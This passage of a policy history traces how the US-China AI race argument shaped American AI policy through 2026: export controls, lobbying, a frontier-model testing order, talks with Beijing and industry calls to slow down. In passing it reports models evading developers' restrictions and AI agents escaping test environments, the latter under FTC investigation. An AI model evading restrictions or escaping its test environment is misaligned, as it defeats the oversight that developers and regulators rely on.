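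The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order that November, is meant to give scientists a shared platform of data, computing and AI models. It superficially resembles the programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had requested a year earlier. The order calls this a "pivotal moment," in language that FedScoop quoted, and compares the project's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke of breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials science, according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*. The Department of Energy has to report each year on how the platform is running, what research it has produced and what has reached the market. Those topics do not include progress toward AGI, which a government trying to acquire it would presumably also want to track.

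Either the commission or Chris Wright, the energy secretary, may have made the Manhattan Project a more respectable comparison for AI. Wright had already used the comparison, and his department runs the mission. Either way, Trump adopted the comparison but not the goal. FedScoop also noted that the administration had been cutting research funds to universities, which Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser, called an "assault" on research. The cuts are hard to reconcile with a belief that the country is in a scientific race for survival, though most AGI research happens in companies.

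### Did companies do most of the work?

Transformer's history argues that companies did more than anyone to sell Washington on the race. Having their people move into government helped CSET under Biden and investors under Trump. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, among others. Peter Thiel, another technology investor, had given $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

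Companies also cited competition with China to oppose regulation long before the Action Plan. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Meta later started two political funds, one of them for California. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to spare AI companies the cost of complying with differing state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order among his achievements. The order closely matches what the companies had been asking for, but their spending alone shows only how much they cared about the policy, not whether they influenced it.

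Nvidia's experience is more informative, because the company wanted much the same thing from two administrations. It lost under Biden, when the Commerce Department followed the 2022 controls a year later by banning the weaker chips Nvidia had since designed for China. The department had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip similar to one of them, but the White House and three other agencies refused. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024.

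Under Trump, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took his case directly to the president and won. The National Security Council had by then lost many of its technical experts, and a former official compared the result to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Nvidia's growing wealth probably helped, but the larger change was that the president made the decision himself, with fewer experts there to argue against it.

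The companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment did better than Nvidia even under Biden. According to one person familiar with the talks, they cooperated enough to persuade officials that narrowly targeted rules would work, and they kept a lot of business in China.

The companies did much more to spread the race story and loosen the export controls than to create them. Biden's officials imposed the 2022 controls despite protests from some of the richest companies in the country. CSET and the commission had the power to overcome such opposition only while their former staff were in office.

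### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order under which companies would voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. Trump called it off hours before the signing ceremony on 21 May. He said he didn't like the draft and didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

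The Washington Post attributed the president's decision not to sign the order to calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Musk denied it and said that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same of Zuckerberg. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) reports both denials. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also names the three men, and says they appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to move faster. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, so the industry was divided.

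Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, called it "gutted". But Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called the revision a minor win for the technology industry in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), because the preview had shrunk from 90 days to 30 and the rest was substantially the same. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also found that many features of the draft had survived. Cooksey seems closer to the truth, since the earlier version was also voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. If the reports about the calls are right, the callers won a twelve-day delay and a shorter preview. The shorter preview could still matter if testers need more than a month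 to find something dangerous.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) cites three factors in Trump's decision to sign at all: models had evaded their developers' restrictions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was skilled at finding flaws in software, and the Pentagon was quarrelling with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, observed that Trump also faced pressure from his own side, because much of his movement favours regulating AI.

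None of these causes is a think tank. Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group had been campaigning for safeguards, said in February that the politics had shifted in his direction "mostly because the capabilities are increasing." His account is believable because campaigners usually claim more credit than that.

Think tanks had at least proposed part of the policy beforehand. In late 2025, Janet Egan and her colleagues at CNAS called for stronger federal testing of advanced models, with a compulsory scheme as a fallback. The June order includes the testing but not the compulsory scheme, and the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. CNAS researchers annotated the order the day after it was signed, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

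Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the testing, and Republican senator Josh Hawley said he "would go farther" and make reporting and monitoring compulsory, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Hawley is at least as tough on China as his colleagues, so a senator can believe in the rivalry and still support rules.

### Talking to Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was an unlikely sponsor of the channel with China that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up at their May summit. Shortly before the summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for Washington. Around the same time, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." A negotiator with that view could still agree on how to handle an accident, but he is unlikely to offer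 to slow AI development.

Think tanks wanted the talks to go further. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to use a dialogue planned for September to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) argued that the threat from the most advanced AI should top the two leaders' agenda. Both pieces came out months after the governments had agreed to talk, so neither can have caused the agreement.

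### The companies ask to slow down

On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their best models more slowly. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's researchers applied the same game to the United States and China, but Martin applies it to firms a few miles apart. Martin also points to financial pressure, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay came out. These pressures would remain even if China stopped working on AI.

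*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, set out what a slowdown would require. The companies had no agreed standard for a slower pace, such as a limit on computing power or on what models can do. They would also need a way to check on each other, perhaps through independent evaluators working inside each company. The government would have to remove legal obstacles to coordination, which competition law may forbid, and then bind any company that refused to join. Leicht thought Trump was not interested and Congress was unlikely to act in time.

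The politicians who objected talked mainly about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge, and Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they create but that America had to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays both remarks from Reuters. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had used the same argument to support every request on its list. Johnson was now using it against OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted to slow down.

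Beijing's response made Johnson's position easier to defend. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as "fearmongering," and for now Americans who say that China won't slow down can quote it. In Qi's article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts say that both American camps want to contain China and disagree only about how. Singer thinks that Beijing's reaction reflects the state of relations more than a settled view, and that it could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

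Some researchers accepted the politicians' framing even as they questioned it. Brookings has published some of the better evidence against a race to AGI, but its podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) frames the problem as Johnson did.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Later in September Trump hosted the companies at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk signed a one-page safety accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. The accord has no penalties or timetable, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

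The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. Trump wrote in a post that it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

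Despite the name, the announcement does not commit the government to building or preventing superintelligence in the sense of AI far beyond human ability. The force has no budget or legal authority. Ferguson has more power in his other job, where he is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their test environments.

Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, proposed a commission with a firmer basis, created by Congress. In Baird (2026), *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, she called for a first report within six months, so that a new Congress could legislate in the spring. She wanted the commission to consider who should enforce rules on developers and what agreements to seek with China, which she thought had its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. She argued that placing independent reviewers inside the companies should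 not wait for the report.

### Does the race argument still block restraint?

The argument that the US must beat China no longer blocks every AI safety measure. In 2026 Trump accepted government testing of American models, talks with Beijing and a safety accord, although an earlier Action Plan had treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning the race. But all three were voluntary or did not specify either side's obligations, and none required a company to train its next model more slowly. When a proposal would have caused delays, as with the 90-day preview and the September call, someone in power cited China and the proposal was scaled back or stalled.

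The China argument may get too much credit for Trump's dislike of the May draft. He could have disliked it because Musk or Zuckerberg did, if they called him, and then given China as the reason because it sounds better. It is easier to tell which explanation is right when the companies and the China hawks want different things. They did in September, when most of the leading companies asked for a slower pace and the politicians still said no. This is only one case, and the companies had not agreed on what they were asking for, but it suggests that the argument now has supporters who no longer depend on the companies to make it.

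The idea that America must stay ahead in AI has spread even to Baird's proposal, which called for regulation, reviewers inside the laboratories and agreements with Beijing. She still described the task as protecting the future of AI "while maintaining America’s lead in AI development."
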